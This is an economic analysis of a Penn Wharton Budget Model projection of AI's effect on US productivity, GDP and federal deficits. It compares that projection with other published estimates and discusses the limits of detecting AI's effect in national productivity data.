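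Even if firms had adopted every profitable use by 2035, the gain that year would be only about 1.9%. For the gain to be much larger, AI would have to be worth using in more of the economy, or save more on each task, than Arnon assumes. Rapid adoption could be a sign of either, since firms have more reason to adopt a tool that saves them more. But adoption could also be rapid because firms are taking up an equally valuable technology sooner, and the number of users alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

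## What the projection leaves out and how it compares with other estimates

However quickly firms adopt AI, the formula counts only the benefit of doing existing work with less labor. Arnon lists three effects it leaves out: changes in product quality, new products and tasks, and AI's influence on innovation. The formula also omits the extra investment that higher productivity brings, which Arnon doesn't list but which is the easiest omission to quantify.

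### Quality, new products and innovation

Accounting for changes in quality could raise or lower the estimate. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, one of the seven studies behind the 25% labor saving, ChatGPT sped up the professionals' work and improved its quality by 18%. Arnon lists both results, but his average seems to include only the speed gain. If an insurer replaced its phone staff with a chatbot that resolved fewer complaints, its labor costs would fall and the formula would show a gain, even though customers got worse service. GDP figures would capture only part of either change, because statisticians struggle to put a price on clearer writing or a wasted phone call.

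Including new products would most likely raise the projected gain. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that AI's productivity gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from cutting costs. If so, the formula leaves out the larger part of the benefit. But measured gains at these firms lagged behind the gains executives perceived, so the survey is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

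New tasks, such as checking contracts that AI has drafted, may matter more for wages than for TFP. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models them as work for people whose old tasks AI has taken over. In its model, the new tasks protect labor's share of income but don't raise TFP. Acemoglu warns that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, could have negative social value.

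Innovation could change the result most, because a discovery can raise productivity far beyond the task that produced it. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Carollo and colleagues cite this solution and the use of AI coding tools to speed up AI research as signs that AI is already accelerating research and development. Arnon allows that AI could also slow innovation. That might happen, for instance, if AI produced so many weak papers that researchers spent their time sifting through them.

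A proof doesn't raise output by itself, though. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, which they published the day after OpenAI's solution, agree that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they argue that double-digit economic growth would need five things to be true at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever it automates.
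- Firms find buyers for the extra output and invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

The second condition is especially hard to meet because people may use the money they save to pay for housing or for care from another person, which AI can't supply as easily. The lasting lift that PWBM projects is doubtful for the same reason.

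This argument is a good reply to forecasts of 10% growth, but it doesn't support PWBM's much smaller number. Moll and Imas call growth of 4–5% a year a "much more reasonable baseline" for the next 10 to 15 years, though they say this isn't a forecast. Ten years of growth at 4.5% a year instead of 1.8% would leave output about 30% higher, which is about 20 times the gain PWBM projects for 2035.

Korinek and colleagues find a small role for innovation by 2030. In their model, an economy that AI makes 5% larger also spends 5% more on research, which raises TFP growth from 1% a year to 1.05% at most. Good ideas also become harder to find, so a lasting 1% increase in research eventually adds only about 0.35% to the stock of ideas. By this report's reconstruction, their estimates imply that PWBM's 1.5% gain would lead to about 0.3% more TFP through innovation, spread over decades. They call their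 innovation effects a likely lower bound because the model omits some ways AI research could speed up further automation. Innovation would overturn PWBM's result only if AI helped researchers far more than it helps the average worker.

### Extra investment

Arnon gives GDP the same percentage gain as TFP. In a standard growth model, GDP eventually rises by more:

> Long-run GDP gain ≈ TFP gain ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

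If TFP rises by 1.5%, the same workers and machines produce 1.5% more. Each machine now earns more, so firms buy more machines until the return falls back to its usual level. By then, capital has grown by the same percentage as output. With a capital share of one third, both end up 2.25% higher. Of the 2.25% rise in output, 1.5 percentage points come from TFP and a third of the total, or 0.75 points, comes from the extra capital.

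On this basis, the gain in 2035 GDP could approach $1 trillion instead of $670 billion, and the 3.7% gain for 2075 would become about 5.6%. The $1 trillion figure is an upper limit for this model, since firms need years to build up their capital and much of the TFP gain arrives only after 2030. People must also fund the investment by saving more or borrowing abroad, so their living standards rise by less than GDP.

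Acemoglu's GDP estimate exceeds his 0.66% TFP gain for the same reason. With a capital share of one third, a 0.66% TFP gain raises GDP by about 1%, and a stronger investment response would raise it further. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put his GDP gain at less than 2% over ten years.

GDP could also rise by more than the standard formula implies if AI replaces workers instead of helping them. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP rises by 3.1% by 2030. With their capital share of 40%, the formula would give a GDP gain of about 5.2%, but their model gives 8.3%. Three quarters of AI use in this scenario automates a task outright. The displaced workers eventually produce something else, and the economy needs 13.8% more capital. If investors supplied capital less readily, the GDP gain would be 6.4%. PWBM's GDP figure could therefore be well short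 even if its TFP figure is right.

### The effect on the federal deficit

Arnon also estimates that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion in total between 2026 and 2035. He calls this analysis "very preliminary" and doesn't show the calculation.

The figure is plausible given Arnon's projection. Applying his yearly path to the GDP implied by CBO's budget figures gives about $3 trillion of extra output over ten years. CBO expects federal revenue to be about 17.5% of GDP in 2026 and 17.8% in 2036, so the government would collect a little over $500 billion of that output. Higher spending could offset some of this revenue because, as Smetters pointed out, Social Security benefits rise with wages. CBO projects that annual deficits will grow from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036. If they grow steadily, they total about $24 trillion over Arnon's ten years, and AI would reduce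 that total by less than 2%. These totals are reconstructed from Arnon's and CBO's figures.

Third Way made a similar estimate in June 2026 by entering PWBM's yearly additions to TFP growth into a CBO workbook that shows how changes in the economy affect the budget. It found that AI could reduce federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035 and raise real GDP by 1.9%. Because Third Way used PWBM's productivity figures, the closeness of its debt estimate to PWBM's $400 billion supports only the step from productivity to the budget and isn't independent evidence about AI. The 1.9% is between PWBM's 1.5% and the 2.25% that a full capital response would bring, which suggests that the workbook allows for some extra investment.

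The memo gives two figures for how much the 2035 deficit would shrink, 0.3 percentage points of GDP in the text and 0.1 points (from 5.8% to 5.7%) in an endnote. The larger figure fits the other results better. If the savings grow in line with PWBM's GDP gain, about $100 billion of them would come in 2035, a little over 0.2% of GDP. Dividing the remaining deficit by a larger GDP lowers the ratio by another 0.1 points. The larger GDP alone, without any savings, would produce roughly the endnote's figure.

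More optimistic assumptions about productivity produce much larger savings. Third Way cites an estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale that the 2035 deficit would be 1.6 points of GDP smaller under the middle productivity scenario from a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey. The reduction fell to 0.8 points once the Budget Lab allowed for people leaving the labor force and for spending on displaced workers. AI's effect on jobs could therefore matter as much to the budget as its effect on output.

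### Other estimates

The table compares the main estimates. The last column spreads each gain evenly over the years it covers, so that a six-year gain can be compared with a ten-year one. The PWBM averages and CBO's ten-year total are reconstructions.

| Estimate | Measure | Horizon | Result | AI's average contribution per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP level | 10 years | 0.66% higher | 0.07 |
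| CBO, February 2026, as reported by Third Way | TFP growth | 10 years | about 1% higher in total | 0.1 |
| PWBM | TFP level | 2025 to 2030 | 0.6% higher | 0.10 |
| PWBM | TFP level | 2025 to 2035 | 1.5% higher | 0.14 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP level | 10 years | 6.8% higher | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | TFP level | start of 2030 | 0.7% higher | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | TFP level | start of 2030 | 3.1% higher | 0.51 |
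| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | TFP level | start of 2030 | 13.4% higher | 2.10 |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey | total GDP growth | by 2030 | 2.5% a year | not separated |

PWBM's yearly figures are close to CBO's in 2027 and 2028 and then rise above it. The gap with Acemoglu comes from exposure.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also use Acemoglu's formula, but with higher values throughout. According to the MIT Stone Center, they assume that 60% of GDP is exposed to AI, that using AI is profitable for half of that, and that it cuts costs by 40%. The profitable share, which is the input with the weakest evidence, contributes most to the difference from PWBM's estimate. With PWBM's 23% in place of their 50%, their result would fall from 6.8% to about 3.1%, close to the gain that PWBM's later values imply after full adoption. The two estimates would then differ mainly in how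 soon the gain arrives.

Korinek and colleagues use somewhat different inputs: the share of tasks AI affects, how often people use it for those tasks, and the gain from each use. In their modest scenario, AI performs 4% of the economy's work by 2030 and cuts the cost of that work by about 26%. The reconstructed values for PWBM at the end of 2030 are similar, at about 4% of the economy and savings of 27.5%. The two TFP gains are therefore close, though PWBM's is a little lower, at about 0.4% by the start of 2030 and 0.6% by the end.

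They nevertheless group a 2025 PWBM projection by Arnon and Smetters with forecasts that resemble their substantial scenario, in which GDP is 8.3% higher by 2030. The yearly figures in the PWBM brief don't resemble that scenario. AI performs 12% of all work in the substantial scenario and 30% in the extreme one, where the savings per task are also larger. They attach no probabilities to any of the three scenarios.

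Their starting point also suggests that PWBM's early figures are too low. They estimate from usage data that AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026 and that people used it about a tenth of the time on those tasks. If the gain per task matched their modest scenario, AI would already have raised TFP by about 0.25%, four times the gain PWBM projects by the end of 2026. But that gain per task is an assumption based on trials and leading firms, so the true figure could be lower.

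The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about overall GDP growth. The median respondent in each group expected growth of 2.5% a year, 0.7 percentage points above the average CBO projects for the coming decade. The whole difference can't be attributed to AI, because the forecast covers everything that affects growth.

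### What US productivity figures can show

By early 2026, some economists thought AI's effect had become visible. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reported an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing, suggesting that each worker produced more than previously thought. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also read the revised data as showing signs of gains from AI.

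Brynjolfsson himself cautioned that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend. Carollo and colleagues disagree with him about the cause. They find that productivity growth picked up mostly before generative AI spread, so earlier developments probably explain it. Their explanation seems better, since AI can't have caused an increase that began before firms were using it. Carollo and colleagues still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that data on output and jobs showed limited signs of a broad transformation.

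PWBM's projected contribution, 0.01 percentage points in 2025 and 0.05 in 2026, is too small to show in these figures, because ordinary revisions are much larger. The cut to the 2025 job gains equals about a quarter of a percent of US payroll employment. If hours fell in proportion, that revision alone would add about 0.25 points to productivity growth, five times PWBM's projected AI effect for 2026. CBO (2026) estimated output growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 1.2%, in projections it completed in early December. By mid-February, the estimate Ma cited was 3.7%.

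More years of data would help only slowly. Suppose productivity growth typically varies by one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Detecting a steady addition of 0.05 points, at the usual standard of twice the standard error, would take about 1,600 years. Even an addition of 0.2 points, PWBM's peak, would take about a century. Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, compares looking for AI in this "incredibly noisy data" to squinting at it until the effect appears. He thinks there is a good case both that AI is transformative and that its effects have yet to show up.

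Larger effects would be much easier to see. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, TFP grows by 2.3% in the year to January 2030, compared with 1% without AI, and almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027. A few years of such growth would be strong evidence that PWBM's projection was too low. But PWBM's estimate of 1.5% and Acemoglu's of 0.66% differ by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so economists will probably never be able to tell from national productivity figures which was closer.
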